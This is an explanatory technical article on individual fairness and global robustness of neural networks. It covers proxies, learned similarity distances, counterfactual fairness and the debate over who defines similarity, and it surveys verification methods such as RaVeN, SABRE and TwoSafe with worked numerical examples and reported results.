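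Their program starts from 100 people in the test data and alters non-sensitive features. For each person, it also considers a version with different sensitive features, and calculates how each alteration would affect the network's error on both. An alteration that raises both errors tends to make both predictions wrong. One that raises one error and lowers the other tends to drive the predictions apart. Averaged over the four datasets, the program generated about 9,110 inputs:

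| Prediction | Would a correctness test flag it? | Would a fairness test flag it? | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and fair | No | No | 1,385 |
| Correct but biased | No | Yes | 3,979 |
| Wrong but fair | Yes | No | 1,778 |
| Wrong and biased | Yes | Yes | 1,968 |

About three quarters of the faulty predictions would pass one of the two tests. However, the program searches for each kind of fault, so the counts don't show how common the faults are among real applicants. Nobody knows the correct answer for an invented applicant, so the program estimates it from the network's error on the original person and the gradient of that error. The labels "correct" and "wrong" therefore depend partly on the network under test.

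Before any retraining, 88.4% of the networks' predictions overall were correct and 79.3% were fair, but only 73.0% were both. So about 15% of predictions were correct but would have changed for an otherwise identical person with different sensitive features.

Li and colleagues then retrained the networks on inputs from various attacks. Retraining on inputs from PGD, which targets accuracy, raised the fair share from 79.3% to 81.0%, but using inputs from a simpler one-step attack lowered it to 77.1%, so training against robustness attacks didn't reliably improve fairness. Retraining on inputs from their own program raised the fair share to 89.0%, while accuracy fell from 88.4% to 87.3%. These figures use the selection threshold at which most of the retrained networks did best, so they may somewhat overstate how well retraining works.

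*Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) combines the two requirements into one property, robust individual fairness. The network's output must be within ε of the correct answer for every version of a text that differs in sensitive words, such as "he" and "she", and for every allowed rewording of each version.

This implies fairness within 2ε, because two outputs that are each within ε of the same correct answer are at most 2ε apart. The same argument doesn't work for the norm-bounded property, because its formula doesn't include a correct answer. The argument also needs a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. Cross-entropy, a common measure of error that the paper suggests as an example, doesn't satisfy it. With two classes, if two outputs each give the correct class a probability of 0.9, each has a cross-entropy of 0.105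 from the correct answer, but their cross-entropy from each other is 0.325, more than twice as much.

The experiments used four language models that classify text, including BERT, on short biographies, online comments, film reviews and census records rewritten as sentences. An attack replaced words with synonyms, and a separate model checked that the meaning stayed the same. On average, the models resisted 70.9% of attacks on correctness and 97.4% of attacks on fairness. They resisted only 58.8% of attacks that could succeed in either way, though this figure was likely to be the lowest because the attack had more ways to succeed. When the attack aimed for correct but biased predictions, the models resisted 93.2% of attacks by the correctness measure and 81.9% by the fairness measure. When it aimed for wrong but fair predictions, the figures were 71.3% and 93.9%. Testing either property alone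 would therefore have missed many failures. A stronger attack could lower all these figures.

The attack can use different synonyms for the two texts in a pair, such as replacing "talk" with "discuss" in the text about a man and with "chat" in the text about a woman. If the predictions then differ, the cause could be the synonyms rather than the gender. A tolerance on non-sensitive features creates the same ambiguity. When Li and colleagues made identical substitutions in both texts, the rate of correct but biased results fell from 18.0% to 7.9%, and the rate of wrong and biased results from 19.5% to 6.5%. They conclude that identical substitutions miss real violations. But the exact definition of fairness would compare only texts with otherwise identical wording, so by that definition the lower figures are the better measure of bias.

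## Is a network fair if it ignores the sensitive features?

Exact fairness (ε = 0) only requires the non-sensitive features to determine the output, so a lender can satisfy it without a verifier by deleting the sensitive features before training. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call this "fairness through unawareness" in *Counterfactual Fairness*.

A network that satisfies the property exactly gives the same scores as one without the sensitive inputs. Suppose a network f takes age as an input and has ε* = 0. If we set the age input to 40 for everyone, we get a network g that doesn't use anyone's age but gives every applicant the same score as f, provided 40 is a valid age for every combination of the other features. If f satisfies the property only for some ε above zero, g's scores are within ε of f's. So a fairness proof shows that a network behaves almost as if it had no sensitive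 inputs. Whether that is fair depends on what the other inputs reveal about the sensitive ones.

### Proxies

Suppose a town has two districts, North and South, and equal numbers of loan applicants from two ethnic groups, A and B. Ninety percent of group A live in North, and 90% of group B live in South. Both groups repay loans equally often, but the lender's staff have accepted 80% of applicants from group A and 30% from group B, wherever they live. The lender deletes ethnicity from the records of these decisions, keeps the postcode, and trains a network on them.

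In North, the staff accepted 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% of applicants. In South, they accepted 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35%. If the postcode is the only input that helps to predict the decisions, the network learns to give everyone in North a score of 0.75 and everyone in South a score of 0.35. The lender accepts scores above 0.5, so it accepts everyone in North and nobody in South. That is 90% of group A and 10% of group B.

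Changing an applicant's ethnicity has no effect on the score, so ε* = 0 and a fairness certificate would be valid. But the gap between the groups is now 80 percentage points, compared with 50 under the prejudiced staff. A network given ethnicity would have accepted all of group A and none of group B, so removing it did reduce the gap, from 100 points to 80. The postcode is a proxy, a non-sensitive feature that carries information about a sensitive one.

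Some real proxies are even stronger. The Adult dataset, which researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, includes a feature with the values "husband" and "wife". In *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019) trained a network after removing gender, race and the weighted combination of other features that best predicts gender. Changing gender and race never altered its predictions, but swapping "husband" and "wife" altered about 13% of them, compared with 15% for an ordinary network.

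The lender could keep the rule and also check each group's acceptance rate. But the rates can be equal even when the lender treats individuals unfairly, for example by choosing men based on their finances and women at random. Alternatively, the lender could enlarge Ω to include changes to proxies.

### A distance that discounts some differences

To do this, we can give each feature a weight θᵢ ≥ 0 and measure how different two people are by

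d(x, x′) = maxᵢ θᵢ · |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|.

If Ω allows every change with d(x, x′) ≤ δ, feature i can change by up to δ/θᵢ, where θᵢ is its weight. When all the weights are 1, every feature can change by up to δ, so the property is norm-bounded robustness under the ℓ∞ norm. A feature with zero weight can take any valid value.

Giving the sensitive features zero weight isn't enough to produce the feature-change form, because the other features can still change a little. Setting δ = 0 excludes those changes, since d(x, x′) ≤ 0 holds exactly when all the features with positive weight are equal. Norm-bounded robustness and the feature-change form are therefore special cases of one property. A proxy such as the postcode can have a small weight. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2023) gets the same family of properties by choosing a separate tolerance δᵢ for each feature, much as John and colleagues do for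 groups of features.

In the toy network f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + max(x₁, x₂), suppose x₁ may change by up to a and x₂ by up to b. The worst case is the move from (0, 0) to (a, b), so ε* = a + max(a, b). With a weight of 1 for x₁, this gives:

| δ | Weight of x₂ | Largest change to x₁ | Largest change to x₂ | ε* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 (norm-bounded robustness) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
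| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 0 (feature-change form) | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

Separate weights can't describe a proxy that consists of several features. Postcode and occupation might each say little about ethnicity but reveal it when combined. The Mahalanobis distance can deal with combinations:

d(x, x′) = √((x − x′)ᵀ S (x − x′)).

If the matrix S is the identity, this is the ℓ2 norm. Other choices of S can give less weight to any direction in feature space, including one that changes several features at once.

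### Learning which differences to ignore

Yurochkin and colleagues learn S from data. They train a simple model to predict the sensitive feature from the other features, and treat the model's weights as a sensitive direction. S removes the part of x − x′ that lies along this direction. For a unit vector a in this direction, S = I − aaᵀ.

For example, let the two non-sensitive features be income and how far south someone lives, both scaled from 0 to 1, and let a = (−0.6, 0.8). A low income and a southern address then both predict group B. Two applicants who differ by (−0.3, 0.4) are at distance 0 because this difference lies along a, while two who differ by (0.4, 0.3) are at distance 0.5.

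The distance therefore ignores a drop of 0.3 in income if it comes with a move of 0.4 to the south. If we set δ = 0 and ε = 0, the network has to ignore it too, so its score can depend only on 0.8 × income + 0.6 × southern position. If the score rises with income, it must also rise as the address moves south, which compensates people in the south for their lower incomes. Some people would object to that, and we can't tell from the regression that produced a whether they are right.

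Yurochkin and colleagues train a network with this distance using a method called SenSR. For each person in the training data, SenSR searches for a comparable person on whom the network does badly, then trains the network on that person. The search penalizes all changes except those along sensitive directions. On Adult, swapping "husband" and "wife" changed only about 7% of the resulting network's predictions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on high earners and on low earners, was 78.9%, compared with 82.9% for ordinary training.

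The result depends on who chooses the sensitive directions and how. In another experiment, a network that rated words as positive or negative scored typically white American names higher than typically African-American ones, with an average gap of 7.01. SenSR reduced the gap to 0.11 with directions derived from those same test names, and to 0.30 with directions derived from a list of 11,000 popular baby names. But the baby names worked better on two sentences that contained no names and were identical except that one was about Italian food and the other about Mexican food. The gap between those sentences fell from 4.10 to 0.23 with the baby names and only to 1.11 with the test names.

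### A guarantee for every similar pair

SenSR limits the network's error on average, so it can't rule out a badly treated pair. Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, use the same kind of learned distance but want a bound for all pairs. (They use δ and ε the other way round.) They require

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for all x and x′ in X with d(x, x′) ≤ δ,

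where f is a predicted quantity or the probability of a class. To bound ε*, they write the search for the worst pair as a mixed-integer program in which both inputs are variables.

Such a program needs linear constraints, and the sigmoid function, which turns the final score into a probability, isn't linear. A local robustness check can leave out the sigmoid because the class depends only on whether the score is above or below zero, but a fairness check has to include it because the effect of a change in score on the probability depends on the starting score. Raising the score from 0 to 1 increases the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 4 to 5 increases the probability only from 0.982 to 0.993. Benussi and colleagues therefore enclose the sigmoid between two functions made of straight line segments. With 32 grid points, the error is about 0.00001.

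The condition d(x, x′) ≤ δ isn't linear either. It describes a rounded region, which the method replaces with the box around it. This keeps the bound valid but can make it loose. If 30 directions count towards the distance, the corners of the box are √30 ≈ 5.5 times as far away as δ allows. The program may therefore return a pair that is too far apart to count as similar.

They tested small networks on Adult, two credit datasets and a dataset of local crime rates. The table shows their results for the first three with δ = 0.2. The group gap is the equalised odds difference, the largest difference between groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate.

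| Data | Training | Upper bound on ε* | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sensitive features deleted | 0.848 | 83.1% | 71.8% | 0.663 |
| Adult | SenSR | 0.063 | 69.4% | 74.3% | 0.550 |
| Adult | Mixed-integer | 0.006 | 71.5% | 76.1% | 0.600 |
| Credit default | Sensitive features deleted | 0.230 | 81.7% | 64.8% | 0.014 |
| Credit default | SenSR | 0.024 | 74.3% | 68.7% | 0.021 |
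| Credit default | Mixed-integer | 0.008 | 77.9% | 69.9% | 0.007 |
| German credit | Sensitive features deleted | 0.090 | 75.1% | 62.3% | 0.384 |
| German credit | SenSR | 0.107 | 70.5% | 71.9% | 0.295 |
| German credit | Mixed-integer | 0.002 | 68.5% | 71.9% | 0.304 |

"Mixed-integer" is the paper's own training method. For each person in the training data, it solves a mixed-integer program to find the similar person whose output differs most, and penalises the difference. Training this way took about two hours for the smallest network on the Adult dataset, compared with 21 seconds for training with the sensitive features deleted.

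With the sensitive features deleted, the bound on Adult is 0.848, so two "similar" people could have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 without exceeding it. The bound is loose, so such a pair may not exist, but the much lower bounds for the other networks guarantee that they treat all similar pairs more evenly.

That guarantee has a price. If the numerical features run from 0 to 1, five steps of 0.2 cross the whole range of any one of them. With ε* at most 0.006, changing someone's age or weekly hours from the minimum to the maximum can then move the predicted probability by at most 0.03. The network achieves its fairness partly by making very little use of these features. It also classifies fewer people correctly than a network that predicts a low income for everyone, which would be right about 76% of the time on Adult. (That network's balanced accuracy would be only 50%, though.)

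Perhaps more surprisingly, the group gap on Adult fell only from 0.663 to 0.600, although the bound on ε* fell by a factor of about 140. SenSR has a weaker guarantee but a smaller gap. So a very strong guarantee under a learned distance can leave most of a disparity between groups.

### Similarity as a written rule

*Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) defines similarity with a logical formula instead of a learned matrix. Under one such formula, two people are similar if all their categorical features except race are equal and each numerical feature differs by at most α.

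A regulator chooses the formula. A data producer then trains an encoder, a network that turns each person's record into a list of numbers, with similar people's lists close together. Companies train their classifiers on these lists. To certify a decision about one person, the producer computes the largest distance r between that person's list and the list of anyone similar. The company then proves that its classifier makes the same decision for every list within distance r of that person's. The company needs only the list and r, not the original record or the formula.

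Under a rule that allowed both categorical and numerical differences, this raised the share of people with certificates in the Adult test data from 47.5% to 97.6%, while accuracy fell from 83.3% to 81.3%. For law students, the certified share rose only from 11.6% to 28.9%. On the German credit data it rose from 68.0% to 95.5%, but accuracy fell from 76% to 70%, which is about the accuracy of labeling every applicant a good risk. These certificates are local, so each new applicant needs a new one.

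*Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to images by using a generative model to describe the set of similar people. Khedr and Shoukry's verifier checks all pairs in X, with a tolerance for each feature. More recently, *Correct-By-Construction* tried to guarantee fairness throughout training, but it uses the rule that only sensitive features may differ. A network without sensitive inputs satisfies that rule automatically, so the guarantee doesn't address proxies.

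### Changing what a feature causes

A learned distance discounts the postcode because postcode correlates with ethnicity. Kusner and colleagues instead consider what a person's record would have been if they had belonged to another group. A predictor is counterfactually fair if its predictions for the person would have had the same distribution in that case.

Working this out requires a causal model, a set of equations that describe how each feature arises from other features and from unobserved background factors. The calculation first infers a person's background factors from their record, then changes the sensitive feature and recomputes every feature that depends on it.

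One of Kusner and colleagues' examples is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. To put numbers on this, let A be 0 or 1 depending on race, let U be aggressiveness, and let the preference for red be R = U + A. A driver with A = 0 and R = 0.3 must have U = 0.3. If this driver had been of the other race, R would have been 1.3. Two ways of predicting risk give these results:

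| Predicted risk | Change A only | Change A and its effect on R |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.3 → 1.3 |
| R − A | 0.3 → −0.7 | 0.3 → 0.3 |

The predictor R ignores race and satisfies the feature-change form with ε = 0, but it charges one race more for no good reason. The predictor R − A equals U, so it is counterfactually fair and more accurate. But it needs race as an input and has ε* = 1 under the feature-change form. Deleting race can therefore create unfairness, and a verifier for the feature-change form would reject the better predictor.

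In this example, each driver has exactly one counterfactual record, so a verifier could check counterfactual fairness by using a set Ω(x) that contains only that change. But finding that record requires knowing the causal equations, which is hard. If the true equation were R = U + 2A, the predictor R − A would still charge one race more. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) defines counterfactual fairness relative to a true causal model, which the fitted model only approximates. Nobody can observe the same driver as a member of both races, so data alone usually can't show that the equations are right. By contrast, choosing Ω for the feature-change form requires only a list of the sensitive features and their valid values.

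Counterfactual fairness can also be very strict. According to *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), a predictor can use any variable that the sensitive feature doesn't cause. If ethnicity affects where people live, what schools they attend and what they earn, few of a lender's usual features qualify, and the lender would have to estimate background factors instead. Kusner and colleagues mention variants that allow some causal paths and forbid others, but someone has to decide which to allow.

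Researchers also dispute how much the definition differs from statistical parity. If the background factors have the same distribution in every group, a predictor that uses only those factors accepts every group at the same rate. An earlier paper's title calls counterfactual fairness "basically demographic parity", another name for statistical parity, but *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects this. At the least, statistical parity clearly does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. The lender that picks men by their finances and women at random can accept both at the same rate, but many of its decisions would change if the applicant's gender did.

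### Who decides which people are similar

All of these methods need someone to decide which differences between people should matter. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) objects that individual fairness therefore depends on prior moral judgements and can't serve as a definition of fairness.

Whether a network counts as fair depends on how we define the distance between people. In an extreme case, we could define it as |f(x) − f(x′)| for whichever network f we are judging. Two people within a distance ε of each other would then always get outputs within ε, so any network would count as fair. A less extreme distance could have a similar effect if it reflects the same prejudices as the network. Fleisher warns that methods for learning similarity may encode people's implicit bias, and also argues that for many tasks the relevant values are too different in kind to combine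 into a single distance.

Even with a perfect distance, a system can treat similar people alike and still be unfair. Fleisher describes a system that recommends rejecting every college applicant. It treats all applicants alike, but those who could have succeeded at college still have a legitimate complaint. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness is one tool among several for reducing bias.

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that individual and group fairness can reflect the same moral concerns and don't conflict in principle. In the town with two districts, for example, if a regulator decides that applicants who differ only in their postcode are similar, the network has to treat North and South alike, and the gap between the ethnic groups disappears too. If the regulator counts the postcode as a relevant difference, the network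 passes the individual test and the gap remains. People who disagree here about which kind of fairness to require may really be disagreeing about whether the postcode should matter.

The best defence of a formal similarity measure is that it shows which differences between applicants a lender thinks matter. A lender always makes some judgement about this, but without a formal measure it may never state it. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that even a careful regulator may unconsciously build biases into a rule like theirs, but anyone can read the rule and object that α is too small or that the list of sensitive features is too short. A violation also gives critics two specific applicants to discuss. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any failure of individual fairness should provide finite evidence of this kind.

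This defence is much weaker for a learned distance. Few people could look at a matrix for the 40 features in Adult and see which combinations of changes it ignores. Anyone who uses such a distance should at least publish examples of people it treats as identical, so others can judge whether they agree.

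## How is robustness to bounded changes proved or refuted?

Given an input set X, a limit δ on input changes and a limit ε on output changes, a computer can try to decide whether a network has the property. One allowed pair of inputs whose outputs differ by more than ε is enough to refute it, but a proof has to cover every allowed pair, which is much harder.

### Two copies side by side

The product network runs two copies of a network side by side. For the toy network f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂), it has four inputs, four ReLU units and two outputs. If X is the unit square and each feature can change by up to δ = 0.1, the two outputs differ by at most 0.2. A verifier has to bound this difference as tightly as it can.

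The crudest method bounds each output separately and compares the ranges. Each copy's output lies between 0 and 2, so the outputs can differ by at most 2, a bound that is ten times too high. It would still be 2 if δ were 0.001, because the calculation doesn't take into account how close x and x′ are.

A better method tracks how each output depends on the inputs, so that whatever x and x′ have in common cancels. The method is exact for weighted sums. The sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative in the unit square, so the first ReLU doesn't change it, and its values in the two copies differ by exactly Δx₁ + Δx₂.

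The second unit is harder because its input z = x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1 to 1, so the ReLU is sometimes active and sometimes not. Such a unit is called "unstable", and verifiers usually replace it with a region that has straight edges, which here allows any output from max(0, z) to (z + 1)/2. If z is 0 in both copies, both true outputs are 0, but the region allows 0 in one copy and 0.5 in the other. The bound on the change in f becomes 2δ + 0.5, which is 0.7 for δ = 0.1. Even if both copies receive the same input, the verifier can't rule out a difference of 0.5.

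Athavale and colleagues use this network to make the same point in their 2026 paper. Subtracting their approximations of the two copies leaves a possible difference of 1 between identical runs. (Their error term for the second unit is twice as large as it needs to be. With the smaller term the difference would be 0.5, and their output range for a single copy would be 0 to 2.5 instead of 0 to 3.)

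### Generating the pairs with another network

In practice, some verifiers also can't check this property directly. They accept only a box of inputs and a simple condition on the output, but the pairs (x, x′) within δ of each other don't form a box.

Boetius and Leue get around this by attaching two small auxiliary networks to the product network. They construct these networks by hand, rather than training them, so that the networks compute exact rules.

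The first auxiliary network generates the pairs. It takes an input x from X and a list of shifts τ, each between −δ and δ, and returns x and x + τ, with the second moved back into X if it has left. Its own inputs, x and τ, do form a box. The second auxiliary network takes the two outputs y and y′ of the original network and returns

ε − maxⱼ |yⱼ − y′ⱼ|.

The property holds exactly when this number is never negative. For example, x = (0.8, 0.2) and τ = (0.1, 0) give the toy outputs 1.6 and 1.8. If ε = 0.15, the number is −0.05, so the pair is a counterexample. ReLU units are enough to build both auxiliary networks, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b and |a| = max(a, −a).

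Checking other relations requires changing only the auxiliary networks. To check whether K is a valid Lipschitz constant, the first auxiliary network forwards any two inputs and the second computes K‖x − x′‖ − ‖y − y′‖. A rule about classes, such as the condition for abstaining classifiers, combines score comparisons with "and" and "or", which are expressed as a minimum and a maximum respectively.

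The relation is easy to get wrong, though. One of Boetius and Leue's examples is monotonicity, where raising one feature must never raise a certain output. Their generator takes two arbitrary inputs and, if necessary, swaps their values of that feature so that the second input's value is never lower. But the other features can differ too. Two inputs with the same value of the chosen feature then count as a pair in either order, so they must have equal outputs, and only a network that ignores every other feature can pass. Giving both inputs the same values for the other features would fix this.

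Boetius and Leue prove that checking the combined network is equivalent to checking the original property, but they ran no experiments. They recommend α,β-CROWN as the verifier because it accepts networks with this kind of structure. They say their construction doesn't remove the need for specialised techniques. In the toy example, a general verifier that approximates the ReLU units in each copy separately still starts with the error of 0.5.

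### Tracking the difference between the copies

Specialised methods add a variable for the difference between each unit's values in the two copies of the network. Fukuda and colleagues describe two such methods: interleaved twin-network encoding (ITNE), which Wang, Huang and Zhu introduced in 2022, and RaVeN, which Banerjee, Xu and Singh introduced in 2024.

The calculation starts with input differences between −δ and δ and goes through the network layer by layer. Weighted sums are easy, because the differences pass through the same weights and the added constants cancel. For a ReLU unit, let d be the difference between the copies before the ReLU and D the difference after it. ReLU never reverses or enlarges a difference, so D is always between 0 and d. If d can range from l (below 0) to u (above 0), two straight lines enclose all the possibilities:

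l(u − d)/(u − l) ≤ D ≤ u(d − l)/(u − l).

In the toy network, the second unit has d = Δx₁ − Δx₂, which is between −0.2 and 0.2, so D is at most (d + 0.2)/2. Adding the first unit's difference of Δx₁ + Δx₂ gives a total of at most 1.5Δx₁ + 0.5Δx₂ + 0.1, which is at most 0.3.

RaVeN also uses information about each copy. If a unit is inactive in both copies, D is 0, and if it is active in both, D equals d. The calculation above used D = d for the first unit.

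The advantage grows as δ shrinks:

| Method | Bound for δ = 0.1 | Bound for δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate output ranges | 2 | 2 |
| Shared inputs, ReLU units approximated separately | 0.7 | 0.502 |
| Differences tracked through each layer | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| True worst case | 0.2 | 0.002 |

A bound of 0.3 still can't settle whether the toy network satisfies the property for ε = 0.25. When a verifier of this kind can't prove the property, it returns the pair of inputs with the largest output difference in its approximation, such as (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.6). The network's actual outputs for this pair are 1.0 and 1.2, which differ by only 0.2, so the pair is a false alarm. For ε = 0.15, it would be a counterexample.

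### Splitting on differences

Fukuda and colleagues' program, SABRE, starts with RaVeN. If RaVeN raises a false alarm, SABRE splits the problem into cases based on whether the difference d between a unit and its twin is positive or negative, whereas verifiers for local robustness usually split on whether a single ReLU unit is active.

In the toy network, one such split is enough. If d ≥ 0 at the second unit, D is between 0 and d, so the output rises by at most (Δx₁ + Δx₂) + (Δx₁ − Δx₂) = 2Δx₁, or 0.2. If d ≤ 0, D is at most 0, and the output rises by at most Δx₁ + Δx₂, which is also 0.2. The same limits apply to falls, so the bound is now exact. Splitting on whether the second unit is active in the first copy would leave the bound at 0.3 in both cases, because the unit in the other copy remains unstable. (Swapping x and x′ turns the case d ≥ 0 into the case d ≤ 0, so for the first split a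 verifier really only needs to check one of them.)

In Fukuda and colleagues' own example, splitting on a single unit leaves an output difference between −0.15 and 0.15, and splitting on a difference gives −0.067 to 0.15. The example is less convincing than it looks, because the second range presumably covers only one of the split's two cases. The two inputs can be swapped, so the full range must be symmetric around zero, and the other case would run from −0.15 to 0.067. Together, the two cases would give the same limit of 0.15 as splitting on a single unit.

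A large network has many units to split on, so SABRE uses the dual of its linear program (a second optimisation problem whose value bounds that of the first) to estimate how much each split would tighten the final bound, and picks the most promising one. SABRE isn't complete. It can run out of differences to split on and still have no answer, because knowing the sign of d doesn't determine D, which can still be anywhere between 0 and d.

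The experiments covered 817 problems. The aircraft network gives collision-avoidance advice, two networks read handwritten digits (MNIST), and the others classify small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. Time limits ranged from seven minutes to two hours. Every splitting method began with RaVeN, so the last four columns count only the problems solved in addition to RaVeN's:

| Network | Neurons | Problems | RaVeN | SABRE | Random choice of difference | Single units, standard choice | Single units, SABRE's estimates |
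|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 44 | 12 | 9 |
| Digits, smaller | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 44 | 23 | 27 |
| Digits, larger | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 11 | 6 | 8 |
| Photographs | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 8 | 28 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Total | | 817 | 115 | 204 | 116 | 93 | 98 |

RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 problems, or 39%, compared with 14% for RaVeN alone. Most problems remained unsolved, even though the image problems only concern inputs very close to one seed image. "Single units, standard choice" imitates RABBit, an earlier splitting method that Fukuda and colleagues couldn't test directly because it checks a different property.

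The photographs are the exception. For δ = 1/256, splitting on single units solved 16 problems and SABRE solved 5, but for δ = 3/256, SABRE solved 8 and the other two methods solved 4 each. When the inputs are very close, the differences inside the network are already small, so splitting on them helps little. Fukuda and colleagues add that the photograph network has many more unstable units than the others, so each split achieves less.

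They also varied how many input features could change, using 45 problems. With an eighth of the features free to change, SABRE solved 41 problems and the single-unit methods solved 39 and 40. With all features free, SABRE solved 24 and the single-unit methods solved 15 and 17. The average number of unstable units rose from 17 to 406 out of 2,068, which helps explain why every method solved fewer problems.

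### Adding confidence

These methods bound changes in scores. A guarantee that covers only confident predictions must also account for softmax, which isn't piecewise linear. Marabou, the general-purpose verifier that Athavale and colleagues extended in 2024, can guarantee an answer only for piecewise-linear functions.

They approximate softmax in two steps. First, let m be the highest score apart from zᵢ, let n be the number of classes, and let Sig(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) be the sigmoid function. Then

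Sig(zᵢ − m − ln(n − 1)) ≤ softmax(z)ᵢ ≤ Sig(zᵢ − m).

The upper bound includes only the strongest competitor, and the lower bound is calculated as if every competitor were as strong as that one. (The paper prints a plus sign before the logarithm, which must be a slip. For five equal scores, softmax gives 0.2, and so does the lower bound with a minus sign, but a plus sign would make the bound 0.8.) The second step approximates the sigmoid with 35 line segments, with an error of at most 0.005.

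For two classes the first step is exact, but for more classes the two bounds can be far apart. The largest gap is

(√(n − 1) − 1)/(√(n − 1) + 1),

which is about 0.17 for three classes, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. To guarantee the property for κ = 0.9 with five classes, the soundness theorem requires a proof for every input whose approximate confidence exceeds about 0.56. Some of these inputs have a true confidence well below 0.9, and the property allows their class to change. If the tool finds such a change, it reports a counterexample that isn't real.

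Athavale and colleagues tested networks of up to 50 neurons on four datasets about people. They proved the networks for income, reoffending and the bar exam robust for confidence above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less. The German credit network needed a threshold of about 0.75.

The income result may be less impressive than it sounds, because a network that gives nearly everyone the same answer is easy to prove robust. This network was right 77% of the time, and always predicting a low income would be right about 76% of the time on that dataset.

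### Describing two nearby inputs with shared unknowns

The same group's 2026 tool, TwoSafe, tracks differences as RaVeN does, but with zonotopes. A zonotope describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of unknowns that range from −1 to 1, so an input between 0 and 1 is written as 0.5 + 0.5a, where a is an unknown. Quantities that share an unknown vary together, and weighted sums preserve this dependence exactly. Each unstable ReLU unit adds a new unknown for the approximation error.

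An earlier method by Teuber and colleagues already used zonotopes to compare two different networks on the same input. Global robustness needs the opposite, one network on two different inputs, and Athavale and colleagues found that the obvious ways to describe these inputs fail. For a feature between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.1, they considered the following:

| Encoding | x | x′ | x − x′ | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
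| Same unknown | 0.5 + 0.5a | 0.5 + 0.5a | 0.1b | x and x′ are always equal |
| Separate unknowns | 0.5 + 0.5a | 0.5 + 0.5b | 0.5a − 0.5b | Difference can reach 1 |
| One extra unknown | 0.5 + 0.5a | 0.5 + 0.5a + 0.1b | −0.1b | x′ runs from −0.1 to 1.1 |
| Halo | 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b | 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c | 0.05b − 0.05c | None |

The first encoding is unsound. It is meant to let the two inputs differ by up to 0.1 but allows only equal inputs, so a verifier that used it would miss every real counterexample.

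The second is sound but ignores that the inputs are close. One could write the difference as 0.1c, with its own unknown c, but then it has no connection to x or x′. For an expression such as (x − x′) − x/2, this version gives a range from −0.6 to 0.1, while the halo encoding gives −0.55 to 0.05.

The third allows x′ to leave the box, so it can produce counterexamples with impossible inputs. Shrinking the shared part from 0.5a to 0.4a keeps x′ inside, but it also limits x to between 0.1 and 0.9, so the verifier doesn't check values of x near the edges of the box.

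In the halo encoding, the shared unknown a sets a point, and b and c move the two inputs away from it by up to δ/2 each, so the inputs are at most δ apart. Athavale and colleagues use the proof checker Isabelle to prove that the encoding covers exactly the pairs in the box that are at most δ apart, as long as δ is smaller than the width of the box.

It also lets TwoSafe split the problem without losing pairs whose inputs fall on opposite sides of a cut, such as 0.45 and 0.55. TwoSafe cuts the range of an unknown, a, rather than X itself. If a is at most 0, both inputs lie between 0 and 0.55, and if a is at least 0, both lie between 0.45 and 1. The two parts overlap by exactly δ, so the pair appears in both.

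At the output, TwoSafe uses a linear program to check, for each pair of different classes j and k, whether x could be confidently classified as j while x′ is classified as k. If confidence is above κ, the top score leads the others by more than ln(κ/(1 − κ)), so the program can use this lead instead of a sigmoid. The symmetric form of the property only compares two confident predictions, so k needs the same lead, while in the asymmetric form k only needs the highest score. If no pair of classes gives the linear program a solution, the property holds. Otherwise, TwoSafe runs the network on the x and x′ from the solution to check whether they are a real counterexample. If they are not, it splits an unknown and tries again.

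Requiring a lead also includes some inputs with confidence below κ. With five classes and κ = 0.9, the necessary lead is about 2.2, but if all four other classes trail by that much, the confidence is 9/13, or about 0.69. TwoSafe may therefore fail to prove some true properties, but its proofs remain valid.

### What TwoSafe proved

Athavale and colleagues tested four networks with a two-hour limit. Besides the bar-exam and aircraft networks, there was one that classifies particles at CERN and one that recognises activities such as walking from 561 sensor readings. These are some of the results:

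| Network | Inputs | ReLU units | δ | κ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Proved, 1.5 s | Proved, 2 s |
| Particles | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.7 | Timed out | Timed out |
| Particles | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | Timed out | Proved, 58 s |
| Particles | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | Proved, 0.7 s | Proved, 38 s |
| Aircraft | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | Timed out | Proved, 6,914 s |
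| Aircraft | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | Proved, 6,742 s | Proved, 6,355 s |
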